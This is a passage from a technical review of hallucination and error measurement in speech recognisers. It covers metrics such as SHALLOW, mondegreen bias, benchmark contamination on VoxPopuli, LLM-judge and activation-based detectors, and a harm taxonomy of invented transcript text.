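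The neck sentence shows why the benchmark keeps the four scores separate. The transcript omits "not" from the six-word reference, "i can not rotate my neck". LF is therefore 0.2 × 1/6, or 0.033, and WER is 1/6, or 0.17. SE is much higher, at 0.61, because the patient now reports the opposite symptom. SE depends heavily on the classifier, which is a separate model. If it labels the pair a contradiction, as it should, SC is 0 and that label alone contributes 0.375 to SE, more than half of the score.

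### Twelve recognisers and their word error rates

Koudounas and colleagues made 1,050 pairs of sentences to test whether each score responds to its own kind of error. They wrote the references by hand, had GPT-4o produce the faulty transcripts, and checked each pair. The set has 150 pairs each for lexical, phonetic and morphological errors, 300 for changes of meaning, 150 for mixed errors, and 150 paraphrases with a high WER but the same meaning.

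The lexical, morphological and semantic scores were highest for the errors they target. The phonetic score was lowest for sound-alikes, as intended. This test is fairly easy because the team designed the pairs to keep the error types apart, while real errors often combine them.

The team then ran twelve recognisers on ten collections of speech, from audiobooks to dinner parties. The table gives the averages for six of them, with the SHALLOW scores multiplied by 100.

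| Model | WER (%) | Lexical | Phonetic | Morphological | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 12.07 | 6.18 | 17.94 | 11.22 | 14.37 |
| Parakeet | 12.54 | 5.38 | 15.33 | 10.59 | 13.33 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 12.76 | 5.17 | 16.25 | 10.56 | 12.71 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 14.20 | 6.74 | 17.75 | 11.13 | 14.74 |
| Canary | 14.26 | 5.43 | 16.14 | 11.05 | 14.98 |
| SALMONN | 99.92 | 13.59 | 27.90 | 16.54 | 23.23 |

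Phi-4 has the lowest WER, but Parakeet and Qwen2.5-Omni do better on all four SHALLOW scores. Koudounas and colleagues attribute such differences to architecture, saying that recognisers built on language models preserve grammar and meaning better but make more sound-alike substitutions. The averages support this only weakly, because Parakeet, a transducer, has a better semantic score than Phi-4, and Phi-4's scores are close to Whisper's.

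The four scores become less correlated as transcripts get worse. At WERs of 10% to 30%, the rank correlation between any two scores is above 0.80. At 50%, the correlation between the lexical and morphological scores is −0.14, and at 90%, the correlation between the lexical and semantic scores is below −0.45. Koudounas and colleagues conclude that WER leaves out the most information when transcripts are bad.

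Part of the separation could come from how the scores are calculated, because the SHALLOW scores have an upper limit and WER doesn't. For a recording of "o my god", SALMONN wrote "i am sorry i did not catch that could you repeat it", with a WER of 4.0, and Whisper wrote "thank you", with a WER of 1.0. SALMONN's extra words raise its WER, but both outputs have a morphological score of 0.40 because neither shares any grammatical relation with the reference and SD can't exceed 1.

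### A profile of errors, not a test for hallucination

One objection to SHALLOW is that it grades every error and so does not measure hallucination specifically. The scores for the six errors above support this objection.

| Transcript | Type of error | LF | PF | ME | SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| thank you | Invented | 0.27 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| and skip that book scene | Misheard | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
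| … with magical stones | Partly invented | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| … the room is empty | One word invented | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| is my cat infected … | One word misheard | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| i can rotate my neck | One word missing | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

The lexical score, which is supposed to capture invented content, is higher for the misheard sentence than for "thank you". It is the same for "cat" as for "empty", although nothing in the sound suggests "empty". The phonetic score differs between those two words, but it is higher still for the neck sentence, which contains no invented words. "Thank you" is grammatical but has the same morphological score, 0.40, as "They sings together every mornings". Writing "I can not breathe" for "i cant breathe" is harmless, yet it has an LF of 0.225, almost seven times that of the neck sentence.

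On the synthetic pairs, the lexical score ranked transcripts almost exactly as WER did (rank correlation 0.98). The semantic score adds the most information beyond WER, since its correlation with WER was only 0.15. SHALLOW is therefore useful for describing how a recogniser's transcripts differ from their references, but a worse score, even for lexical fabrication, is not evidence that the recogniser invents more text.

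### When expectation overrides sound

Some mishearings, like text written over silence, occur because a language prior outweighs the acoustic evidence. A mondegreen is a misheard phrase that still makes sense, such as "kiss this guy" for the song lyric "kiss the sky". In *MondegreensEval*, Kang (2026) had a synthetic voice speak the misheard version and checked whether the recogniser wrote the familiar one instead.

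The benchmark has 190 pairs of phrases: 114 from songs, 41 from conversation and 35 from prayers. The two phrases in a pair never sound identical, so the audio always contains some evidence for the right answer. Kang tested five sizes of Whisper and, for comparison, wav2vec2, a CTC recogniser without a language model.

The first of the two metrics, the Mondegreen Confusion Rate, is the share of clips whose transcript is closer in spelling to the familiar phrase than to the spoken one. The transcript must also be reasonably close to the familiar phrase, which excludes garbled output. The table gives the rate for clean audio and for two levels of added noise. At −5 decibels, the noise is stronger than the speech.

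| Recogniser | Clean | 5 dB | −5 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 8.4% | 8.9% | 17.9% |
| Whisper medium | 8.4% | 12.1% | 20.5% |
| Whisper small | 8.4% | 11.6% | 18.4% |
| Whisper base | 8.4% | 14.2% | 13.2% |
| Whisper tiny | 8.9% | 10.0% | 11.1% |
| wav2vec2 | 4.7% | 9.5% | 0.5% |

Confusion rises with noise, as expected if models rely more on the prior when the audio is less clear. The rate is 14% to 28%, depending on the noise, for the pairs that sound most alike, and below 5% for the others. But wav2vec2, which has no language model, still confuses 4.7% of clean clips, and at 5 decibels its rate is slightly higher than that of Whisper large-v3. When two phrases differ by a sound or two, a small error can by chance make the output closer to the wrong phrase, so only part of Whisper's rate comes from its prior. In heavy noise, the wav2vec2 rate falls to 0.5% because its output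 is too garbled to resemble either phrase.

The second metric doesn't depend on what the model writes. It compares the probabilities that the model gives to the two phrases when it receives the recording of the misheard version:

bias = log P(familiar phrase | audio) − log P(spoken phrase | audio)

A positive value means that the model assigns a higher probability to the familiar phrase than to the one spoken. In Kang's example, the log-probabilities are −12.4 for "kiss the sky" and −21.8 for "kiss this guy". The bias is +9.4, which makes the familiar phrase about 12,000 times as likely. On clean audio, the bias was positive for 72% to 80% of pairs, depending on model size.

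Kang takes this as evidence of a pervasive preference for familiar phrases that does not always show up in the transcript. But Whisper large-v3 favoured the familiar phrase in 76% of pairs and wrote something close to it in only 8.4%. In 74 of the 190 pairs, the two phrases sound quite different, and Whisper hardly ever confused them. Yet it must have favoured the familiar phrase in at least 28 of these 74, even if it did so in every other pair. The preference metric may therefore partly measure how ordinary a phrase is as text. A rare phrase often splits into more tokens, and each extra token lowers its total probability.

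Kang also switched off the option that gives Whisper the text of the previous segment, and the confusion rates didn't change. Kang concludes that the prior is in the model's attention weights. But each clip is one short phrase with no previous segment, so switching off the option removed no text, and one would expect the same rates wherever the prior is.

Expectation can also hide errors in the speech itself. TTS developers often test a synthetic voice by transcribing its output and comparing the transcript with the script. *ASR-Roundtrip Evaluation Can Mask Context- and Convention-Dependent Reading Errors in Chinese News* (2026) reports 46 confirmed cases in which the voice misread the script but the transcript still matched it. In one, the voice read the aircraft name Il-76 as "Il minus seven six", and the recogniser wrote the usual name. Twenty of the cases were sports scores. The paper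 attributes some of the others, such as units of energy, to formatting conventions rather than context.

### Recognisers that repeat a benchmark's mistakes

A recogniser can also learn the errors in a particular test. Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues at the voice-AI company Hume AI investigated this in *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026), using VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament speeches whose reference transcripts contain many mistakes. They ran four recognisers and flagged each place where all four contradicted the reference. This gave 1,113 probable mistakes in 745 clips, or about 3% of all reference words. Human annotators had independently marked 93% of these probable mistakes.

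The team then counted how often each of 11 open recognisers wrote the reference transcript's mistake instead of the words in the audio. The six with the lowest WER on VoxPopuli did so for 18% to 30% of the mistakes, and the other five for at most 10%. For the mistakes that human annotators marked, the rates were 38% to 52% for the six and 7% to 19% for the other five.

In *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*, Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird give two examples of transcripts that repeat errors in the reference. One speaker begins "Thank you, Mr President", but the reference has only "Mr President", and all six models left out the thanks. Another speaker mentions one thousand six hundred amendments, but the reference has "more than 1 amendments", as do the transcripts from Cohere's Transcribe and Phi-4.

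A recogniser that repeats the reference's mistakes scores better on any measure that relies on the reference. If the reference omits an audible "Thank you", a recogniser that writes it is marked as making two insertions, the error that SHALLOW weights most heavily. On VoxPopuli, one of SHALLOW's ten datasets, Phi-4's lexical score is 1.90 and Whisper large-v3's is 3.30, where lower is better. Phi-4 repeated 19% of the reference mistakes and Whisper 2%, so part of Phi-4's lead may come from repeating them. The HALAS annotators avoided this problem by listening to the recordings.

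In another test, the Hume team silenced numbers in the recordings. Some of the strongest models still wrote the right number in 30% to 40% of cases on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks. Such a number is true to the original speech, but nothing audible supports it, so it is a hallucination that happens to be correct. To find out whether the models had simply guessed from the wording, the team calculated what they call the audio lift:

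λ = (log p(number | audio) − log p(number | silence)) / number of characters

The first term uses the recording with only the number silenced, and the second uses a completely silent clip. On VoxPopuli, Cohere's model had a lift of 1.52 per character, which makes a four-character number about 440 times as likely with the partly silenced recording as with the silent clip. When a generic synthetic voice read the same sentences, the lift fell to 0.54, or about nine times as likely. The wording was the same, so the original recordings must have contained some other cue. Whisper's lift was higher with the synthetic voice, so synthetic speech probably doesn't lower the lift in general.

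Whether a model repeats a reference mistake also depends on the recording. The table shows the share of these mistakes that each model repeated when the team changed the surrounding audio.

| Model | Original clip | Only the words around the mistake | Clip followed by 8 seconds of unrelated conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 30% | 13% | 6% |
| Canary-Qwen | 23% | 12% | 5% |
| Granite-Speech | 21% | 12% | 20% |
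| Higgs-Audio | 21% | 12% | 3% |
| Phi-4 | 19% | 9% | 5% |
| Parakeet | 18% | 8% | 6% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 2% | 5% | 2% |

For five of the six models, adding unrelated conversation to the end of a clip removed most of the copied mistakes from the part before it, so the models can recognise the right words. When the team asked Phi-4 to translate the speeches into Spanish, 61% of the translations included the thanks that were missing from all of its transcripts. In Cohere's model, Canary-Qwen and Parakeet, removing a single direction from the activity of one encoder layer reduced the copying to between 1% and 4%.

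These results show that the models respond to cues in the benchmark's audio, but not how they learned to do so. The developers may have trained on the test recordings or selected the versions that did best on the test, or the models may have picked up the parliament's editorial habits from other speeches. New recordings from June 2026, made after all the models were trained, help separate these explanations. Cohere's model repeated 12% of the reference mistakes in the new recordings, down from 30% on the benchmark, while Phi-4 stayed at 19%. Phi-4 seems to have learned editorial habits, such as leaving out courtesies, that also apply to new speeches.

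Cohere's model and Canary-Qwen restored significantly more of the silenced numbers from the original VoxPopuli recordings than from versions in which cloned voices of new parliamentary speakers read the same text. Style can't explain how they restored the numbers, because it doesn't indicate which number is missing. This result is the study's strongest sign that some models have memorised parts of the benchmark. However, the models did no better on speakers who also appear in the training recordings, so overlap between the official training and test sets is not enough to explain the result.

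## Detecting and counting invented text in transcripts

Word error rate (WER) counts wrong words but doesn't distinguish misheard words from invented ones. If a speaker says "ice cream" and one recogniser writes "I scream" while another writes "thank you", each transcript gets both words wrong and has a WER of 1.0, though only "thank you" is invented.

Whole models with almost the same word error rate (WER) can also hallucinate at very different rates. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) tested recognisers on speech that people had recorded at home on their phones. HuBERT, which has no text-generating decoder, had a WER of 58.5%, and SeamlessM4T-large, which has one, had a WER of 58.9%. By the paper's count, HuBERT hallucinated on 14.3% of the recordings and SeamlessM4T on 34.6%. Transcripts with a low WER can contain hallucinations too.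 *HALAS* reports them in transcripts with a WER of only 6.25%, or one wrong word in 16.

Counting errors by character instead of by word matches readers' judgements of transcripts more closely. Sharma, Baneras-Roux and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation*, showed readers a correct text with two recognisers' transcripts of the same recording and asked which was better. Where the readers were unanimous, the transcript they chose had the lower WER in 75.5% of cases and the lower character error rate (CER) in 86.3%. But they judged meaning and readability without hearing the audio, and a mishearing can read just as badly as an invention, so their preferences don't separate the two.

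### Provoking hallucinations with noise

Frieske and Shi devised a test of how easily a recogniser starts to hallucinate. The test needs reference transcripts but no access to the recogniser's training data.

1. Transcribe each recording and keep those with a WER below 30%.
2. Put one second of loud random noise before the speech and transcribe the recording again.
3. Count the new transcript as a hallucination if its WER is above 30%, its similarity to the reference is below 0.2 and its perplexity is below 200.

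The test adds no noise to recordings that already had a WER above 30%, and counts them as "natural" hallucinations if they meet the last two conditions. A model is susceptible if adding noise clearly raises the number of hallucinations.

The similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, o for the output and r for the reference, that represent the two texts:

cos(o, r) = (o · r) / (‖o‖ ‖r‖)

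It is close to 0 for unrelated texts. Perplexity is P(W)^(−1/n), where P(W) is the probability that a language model assigns to a text W of n words. Fluent text has low perplexity, so the third condition excludes incoherent strings of words.

To check the test, Frieske and Shi trained recognisers that ought to fail it. They started with 360 hours of audiobooks and added about 8% mismatched data, in which the text was unrelated to the recording. For one model, they paired each added recording with a different wrong sentence. This model hallucinated more often after noise was added, while a model trained without mismatched data did not. Its average WER was 13.9%, against 11.4% for the model without mismatched data, so WER was only a weak indicator of the problem.

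Another model was trained repeatedly on the same few wrong sentences. Most of its hallucinations were copies of those sentences, whereas the first model mostly wrote text that was not in its training data. This shows that repeated wrong captions can produce repeated hallucinations, which researchers suspect is the source of Whisper's stock subtitle credits.

The test has not worked well in other settings. With 8% mismatched data, hallucinations made up only 1% to 2% of the transcripts for most models, and clear patterns appeared only when Frieske and Shi doubled the amount of mismatched data. They chose the three thresholds by looking at the errors in their own data. The noise settings were also too weak for CommonVoice, a collection of volunteers' recordings that are already noisy. The test can compare models on the same clean speech, but it does not measure how often any of them hallucinates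 in use.

### Language models as judges

Atwany and colleagues replaced the thresholds with a language model. They gave GPT-4o mini the reference and the recogniser's output, and asked it to choose between "hallucination error", "non-hallucination error" and "no error". The hallucination error rate (HER) is the share of recordings in the first category:

HER = number of transcripts with a hallucination error / number of transcripts

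Atwany and colleagues report over 20 recognisers in the published abstract, but their main results cover 17. They sampled 1,000 recordings from each dataset. The table gives some of the results for Whisper large-v3.

| Recordings | WER | HER |
|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| Mock medical consultations | 19.2% | 4.5% |
| Supreme Court speech | 18.8% | 15.4% |
| Simulated air traffic control | 65.3% | 17.6% |
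| Speech with noise designed to mislead recognisers | 33.3% | 49.8% |

The medical and court recordings have nearly the same WER, but HER is more than three times as high for the court recordings. Air traffic control has a very high WER partly because of harmless formatting differences, such as the recogniser writing "23" where the reference has "two three". HER can exceed WER, as in the last row, because it counts recordings and WER counts words.

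The team also asked whether hallucinations increase as recordings become less like audiobooks. They measured the difference with a quantity they call central moment discrepancy:

CMD = (1/L) Σ ‖mean(h_source) − mean(h_target)‖²

Here h_source and h_target are a model's internal features for the audiobooks and for the other dataset, and the sum runs over the model's L layers. The increase in HER had a correlation of 0.91 with this distance, slightly stronger than for WER.

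This high correlation is based on about a dozen datasets, and the ones that differ most from audiobooks also tend to be noisier and more conversational. The distance measures how much a recording differs from audiobooks, not from the model's own training data, and Atwany and colleagues accept that some of the recognisers may have trained on the supposedly unfamiliar datasets.

HER depends entirely on the judge, which never receives the audio. SeamlessM4T transcribed "probably i i had asthma" as "What about Erasmus?" GPT-4o mini and the human annotators both labeled this a hallucination, although "Erasmus" sounds a lot like "had asthma". The instructions are also ambiguous because they classify "significant changes in the meaning" as hallucinations but omissions as ordinary errors, so a transcript that drops the word "not" fits both categories.

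They do not require the output to be fluent, either. HuBERT had an HER of 100% and a WER of 109.8% on the speech with misleading noise. It has no decoder to keep its text fluent, so many of these "hallucinations" were probably garbled text.

To check the judge, GPT-4o mini, Atwany and colleagues had two people label each of 500 transcripts. The two people gave the same label in 71% of cases, a person and GPT-4o mini in 60%, and GPT-4o mini and another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, in 78%. These figures are not corrected for matches that would occur by chance. All 500 transcripts had a WER above 60%, so the check doesn't show how well the judge detects a single invented word in an otherwise good transcript.

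The two language models may have agreed because they made the same mistakes. *CulturalRiddles* (2026), which used language models to grade answers to riddles, reports that its judges shared about two-thirds of their errors.

Atwany and colleagues also tried the thresholds from Frieske and Shi on these transcripts and report an agreement of 0.00 with the human labels. This figure is doubtful, because even random labels would sometimes match. But the thresholds did miss obvious cases, such as "Thank you" for "ripped ocean jumper".

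### What listeners found

The most direct way to find invented words is to listen for them. *HALAS* did this with recordings of earnings calls, in which company managers discuss their results with investors. The collection has 57,390 short segments, with speakers from 27 countries. This was far too many to check by hand for several recognisers, so *HALAS* looked for the segments most likely to contain hallucinations.

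The team transcribed every segment with seven recognisers and calculated the word error rate (WER) between each pair of transcripts, treating one as the reference for the other. If the transcripts differ widely, the audio is probably difficult and at least one transcript may contain invented text. The team started with the segments whose transcripts differed most and worked down. The finished dataset has 3,611 recordings with seven transcripts each.

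Two annotators listened to each recording independently and marked the words that corresponded to nothing in the audio. They used three tags:

- "Hallucination" for invented words.
- "Looping" for words that the speaker did say but the recogniser repeated wrongly.
- "Looping hallucination" for invented words that it also repeated.

A third annotator settled the few disagreements (Cohen's kappa was 0.87) and corrected the supplied reference transcripts, which were often wrong.

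| Recogniser | Recordings with a hallucination | WER | Share of hallucinations from its ten commonest phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 43.8% | 74.2% | 53% |
| Parakeet | 33.7% | 42.9% | 83% |
| Canary-1B | 33.6% | 48.5% | 44% |
| Canary-1B-Flash | 30.4% | 110.5% | 34% |
| Whisper large-v3 turbo | 29.4% | 37.3% | 66% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 23.8% | 31.5% | 59% |
| CrisperWhisper | 21.4% | 41.1% | 48% |

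The top figure may be slightly too high, since the paper's count of 1,518 recordings for Whisper large-v2 equals 42.0%. Looping occurred in 1.1% of recordings on average.

On average, ten phrases made up 55% of a recogniser's hallucinations. A few phrases also dominate with non-speech audio, but the phrases here are different, and hardly any come from video captions. The most common are "you", "thank you", "okay" and "good", and thirteen phrases occurred with all seven recognisers. Because these are everyday words, a list of phrases to delete is of little use here.

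Parakeet hallucinated more often than Whisper large-v3 on these recordings. This is surprising because Parakeet is a transducer, and transducers produced text from silence and noise much less often than Whisper did. That advantage may not extend to difficult speech.

The way the team chose the recordings could explain part of this, because it may favour Whisper in the comparison. If all four versions of Whisper invent the same phrase, their transcripts agree, and the recording is less likely to enter the dataset. A recording is more likely to enter if Parakeet alone invents something, because its transcript then differs from the other six.

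The team picked the 3,611 recordings, about 6% of the collection, because the recognisers did badly on them, so the hallucination rates are much higher than in ordinary use. Whisper large-v3 hallucinated on 858 of the recordings. If it invented nothing in the rest of the collection, its overall rate would be 1.5%. The true rate is probably higher, but nobody has checked the other recordings.

Many of the recordings are also short, some only a quarter of a second. For the detector test set, the team kept only recordings longer than one second with at least three words. The average hallucination rate in that set is 22.6%, compared with 33.6% in the rest of the dataset.

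*HALAS* used GPT-4o mini, rather than its annotators, to rate each hallucination as minor, moderate or severe, where severe means that it contradicts or alters the meaning. For Parakeet, CrisperWhisper and Whisper large-v3, most hallucinations were minor but more than a quarter were severe. For the two Canary models and Whisper large-v2, more than 38% were severe.

The team asked GPT-4o mini about each case five times and took the majority answer. The five answers usually matched (kappa above 0.79), which shows that the model is consistent but not that it is accurate. The paper reports no comparison with human ratings of severity.

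### Missed hallucinations and false alarms

Human labels let researchers measure how well an automatic detector works. The best detector in *HALAS* uses activity inside Whisper large-v3's decoder and has a precision of 53.9%, a recall of 58.5% and an F1 score of 56.1%. At these rates, a batch containing 200 transcripts with invented text would give roughly these results.

| | Detector flags the transcript | Detector does not flag it |
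|---|---|---|
| Contains invented text | 117 | 83 |
| Contains none | 100 | about 1,050 |

Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that really contain invented text, or 117 / 217. Recall is the share of transcripts with invented text that the detector flags, or 117 / 200. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It is high only if both are high. In this case the detector misses 83 hallucinations and raises 100 false alarms.

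The paper also reports an accuracy of 86.4%, which is only slightly higher than that of a detector that never flags anything. Such a detector would be about 85% accurate, because only about 15% of these transcripts contain invented text.

Precision also falls when hallucinations are rarer. The detector flags about 9% of the transcripts without invented text. If it performed equally well on 10,000 transcripts, 150 of which contained invented text, it would catch 88 of those and raise about 860 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in ten would be right. The false-alarm rate would probably be lower on ordinary recordings, which are easier, but precision measured on a dataset where hallucinations are common will not hold in everyday use.

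A language-model judge can greatly overcount or undercount transcripts with invented text. In *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026) gave two judges the prompt from Atwany and colleagues and the corrected references, then compared their answers with human labels. GPT-4o mini had a precision of 30.1% and a recall of 62.6%, so for every 100 transcripts that humans labelled as containing invented text, it flagged about 208, most of them wrongly. Gemini 2.0 Flash had a precision of 50.0% and a recall of 35.7%, so it flagged about 71.

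Some of this gap comes from different definitions, because the prompt is about meaning and the annotators listened for matching sounds. But the two judges used the same prompt on the same transcripts, and their rates would still differ by a factor of almost three.

One could try to correct for a judge's errors. If p is the true share of transcripts with invented text, s the share of these that the judge flags, and f the share of the others that it flags, then:

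reported rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Anyone who knows s and f can solve this for p. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds such error rates into its estimates and allows them to differ between kinds of output. This matters for speech because f can differ greatly between kinds of recording. On the difficult business calls, f was about 26% for GPT-4o mini. On clean audiobooks, the total rate GPT-4o mini measured for Whisper large-v3 was 0.3%, so f must have been close to zero. Correcting the audiobook figure with the error rates from the business calls would give a negative number of hallucinations.

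### Detection without a reference

When people use a recogniser, they have no correct transcript to check its output against. Whisper's no-speech filter works without one, but it discards a segment only if the no-speech probability is high and the average log-probability of the words is low. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* explains that Whisper often gives invented text a high probability and a low no-speech probability, so the filter keeps it.

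Jasiński and colleagues trained a classifier on these two values and a third that detects repetitive text, but its F1 was only 23.6%. Low confidence usually means that the audio is bad, and bad audio causes mishearings as well as invented text.

The team compared this with several other detectors, all on the human-labelled transcripts from Whisper large-v3.

| Detector | F1 with a reference | F1 without a reference |
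|---|---|---|
| Whisper's own confidence values | – | 23.6% |
| Best language-model judge | 58.7% | 32.8% |
| Combination of text measures | 62.8% | 37.7% |
| Activity in Whisper's decoder | – | 62.1% |
| Text measures and decoder activity together | 68.3% | – |

When a reference transcript is available, the text measures include word error rate (WER), character error rate (CER) and similarity of meaning. Without a reference, the most useful measure was the number of characters per second of audio, because some hallucinations contain more text than anyone could have spoken in that time. It was still a weak signal. Given one transcript with a hallucination and one without, it ranked them correctly 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

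The judge in the table is Gemini 3.0 Flash. With the original prompt, it reached 49.3%. Adding a list of Whisper's known hallucinations raised this to 56.2%, and ten examples from the dataset raised it to 58.7%. A stronger judge with better instructions clearly helps, but once the team removed the reference, the judge had only the transcript, in which fluent invented text looks like any other text.

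#### The decoder's internal activity

The most successful detector that doesn't need a reference transcript uses the numbers Whisper's decoder computes as it generates text. These numbers carry information from both the audio and the text, so they may show that the transcript is departing from the recording even when the words look normal.

Glazer and colleagues had earlier trained a linear classifier to tell good transcripts from bad ones, using the activity of one decoder layer when Whisper outputs its end-of-transcript marker. It was right for 93.4% of a small test set from audiobooks. With Qwen2-Audio, the figure was 70.2%.

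This task was easier than finding hallucinations, because the good transcripts had no errors and the bad ones had the highest WERs in the collection, whatever the kind of error. *HALAS* trained the same kind of classifier on human labels. Its F1 was 53.1%, and it missed about half of the hallucinations. Using three layers instead of one raised the F1 to the 56.1% in the example above. The difference between these results and the 93.4% suggests that the decoder's activity reflects the general quality of a transcript much more clearly than it separates inventions from mishearings.

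Telling speech from non-speech is easier still. In another test by Glazer and colleagues, a classifier of this kind separated the two perfectly, even though Whisper had produced words for all the non-speech clips. The speech and the other sounds came from different collections, so differences in the recordings may have helped the classifier. But the result fits the earlier finding that the score of Whisper's no-speech marker responds to the audio.

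Jasiński and colleagues used the activity at every step of the transcript instead of only the last, which raised F1 to 62.1%. The paper also reports 65.5% as a test-set result, but its results table shows that this figure comes from cross-validation, in which the team repeatedly held back part of the data while choosing the design. The difference matters because the paper claims that the detector does better than text measures that use a reference. On the test set it does slightly worse, 62.1% against 62.8%, though this is still a strong result for a method that needs no reference.

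The detectors make different mistakes. The judge, the text measures and the decoder-based detector all caught the same 39% of the hallucinations, mostly longer phrases. All three missed 12%, nearly all single words such as "was" or "the". The judge caught only 40% of single-word hallucinations. The decoder-based detector did best on longer recordings, with a recall of 75% for those over eight seconds. Combining it with the text measures raised precision to 71.0%, but the combination needs a reference transcript, so it is useful for evaluating recognisers and not for warning their users.

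#### Attention maps

A detector can also check whether a model is still following the recording. When an LALM transcribes correctly, the focus of some attention heads moves steadily through the audio as the model writes, forming a diagonal line on a plot of words against audio position. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* shows an example of a Voxtral attention head whose diagonal line disappears during a hallucination, while its attention stays near the beginning of the audio.

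The paper turns this observation into four measures for each attention head:

- The audio ratio is A_audio / (A_audio + A_text), where A_audio is the attention on the recording and A_text the attention on the transcript so far.
- Audio consistency is the correlation between the attention on the audio at one step and at the next. It is high if the attention is stuck in one place.
- Audio entropy and text entropy measure how widely the attention spreads over the audio and the text.

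A simple classifier, trained on 40,000 parliamentary speeches in four languages, combines the averages of these measures across about a thousand heads. On new speeches, the version for Voxtral that used only the audio ratio had a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.61. Its F1 was 0.64, compared with 0.42 for a detector based on the model's uncertainty about each word. It reached this precision even though only 1% to 6% of the test transcripts, depending on the language, contained hallucinations.

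However, the hallucinations in this test were unusually conspicuous. Labelling tens of thousands of transcripts by hand would have cost too much, so the researchers counted a transcript as a hallucination if its WER and its semantic score from the SHALLOW benchmark added up to more than 0.7. They checked this rule on 1,950 transcripts they had labelled themselves. The rule found only 44.3% of the hallucinations in that sample, though 97.9% of the transcripts it selected were hallucinations. The detector's recall therefore applies mainly to the worst cases, and some of its apparent false alarms may be real hallucinations that the rule missed.

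The method was less reliable on other recordings. On telephone calls, the classifiers for Qwen2-Audio flagged between 67% and 79% of the transcripts, although the rule marked only about 21% as hallucinations. They still ranked the transcripts about as well as before, so the main problem was that the threshold did not suit noisier speech. A simple measure of the model's uncertainty had an F1 of 0.58, compared with 0.45 for the best classifier. For Voxtral, a classifier that used fewer measures did about as well as the uncertainty measure.

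Classifiers trained on transcription failed on translation, flagging 84% to 90% of translated speeches in a test where 5% counted as hallucinations. Retraining on translations helped, but the detectors for both models still missed more than 60% of the cases. The most useful heads for one task were mostly not the most useful for the other. Some of this difference could be because the researchers labelled hallucinations differently in the two tasks.

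## Sorting transcription errors by the harm they can do

Some researchers classify transcription errors by their possible consequences, because the number of words a recogniser invents is a poor guide to the harm they could do. An extra "thank you" is a nuisance in a podcast transcript, while an invented drug allergy could change a patient's treatment. The resulting categories differ from those based on an error's form, since a single misheard or missing word can be more dangerous than a whole invented sentence.

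*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known classification of transcription errors by harm. Its error rates come from tests of the version of Whisper that OpenAI offered as an online service in 2023, and OpenAI has since changed that system.

### Comparing two runs of the same recording

The recordings came from AphasiaBank, a research archive of interviews with people who have aphasia and a control group without it. In the interviews, 437 people in the United States described pictures, retold fairy tales and talked about their lives. The team cut nearly 40 hours of this audio into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each, 5,335 of them from speakers with aphasia.

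The researchers transcribed the segments twice, in April and May 2023, because Whisper's invented text often changed from one run to the next while the rest stayed the same. For example, one speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter". Both transcripts began "Take the bread and add butter", but the first continued with softened butter in a mixing bowl and the second with sticks dipped in egg wash. The researchers used software to find segments whose two transcripts differed by several tokens and were longer than the human transcript, then reviewed these by hand.

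The researchers confirmed hallucinations in 187 segments. The paper describes this as 1.4% of transcriptions, but that figure is the share of segments with a hallucination in at least one run. Counting each run separately, 312 of 26,280 transcriptions (1.2%) contained invented text.

The true rate was probably higher, because the method misses invented text that comes out the same both times or replaces speech without making the transcript longer. Stock phrases such as "thank you for watching" are especially likely to repeat exactly, so the method may undercount them in particular.

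### Violence, false associations and false authority

Koenecke and colleagues sorted the invented text into three categories of harm, each with three subtypes. The examples in the table are all words that Whisper added to otherwise fairly accurate transcripts.

| Category | Subtype | What the speaker was describing | What Whisper added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | Physical violence or death | A boy taking an umbrella | "so he killed a number of people" |
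| Violence | Sexual innuendo | A father rescuing a cat | "The others sat next to her and fondled her" |
| Violence | Demographic stereotypes | Fear of traffic | "some men are homeless" |
| Inaccurate associations | Made-up names or places | A ball going through a window | "So when Christina walks over" |
| Inaccurate associations | Made-up relationships | Three men who looked after the speaker | "the leader of the related units were my uncle" |
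| Inaccurate associations | Made-up health conditions | A doctor's appointment | "you got quite a handicap" |
| False authority | Language of video presenters | An acquaintance who used to visit | "You guys at home" |
| False authority | Thanking an audience | Cinderella dancing with the prince | "Thank you for watching!" |
| False authority | Links to websites | A ball landing in a father's lap | The web address of FEMA, the US disaster agency |

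Of the 312 transcriptions with hallucinations, 19% contained text in the first category, 13% in the second and 8% in the third. Some fell into more than one, so 38% contained text in at least one category. These made up about one in every 220 transcriptions the team made.

The categories describe the harm such text could do if someone relied on it. A false statement about violence could count against a defendant, a made-up illness could enter a medical record, and an invented link could help someone carry out a scam. None of this happened in the study, where the speakers were mostly retelling stories and describing pictures. The paper also does not report how often different people would assign the same text to the same category.

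A more basic difficulty is that the categories sort invented words by subject, while the harm depends on where the words appear. "Thank you for watching" counts as false authority even after a fairy tale, where it would mislead few readers. The instruction to take "2 or 3 sticks" in the bread recipe fits none of the three categories, but an invented quantity in a prescription could do serious harm. The categories also exclude loops, because repeating a few words can leave the original meaning intact.

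### What a clinician would conclude

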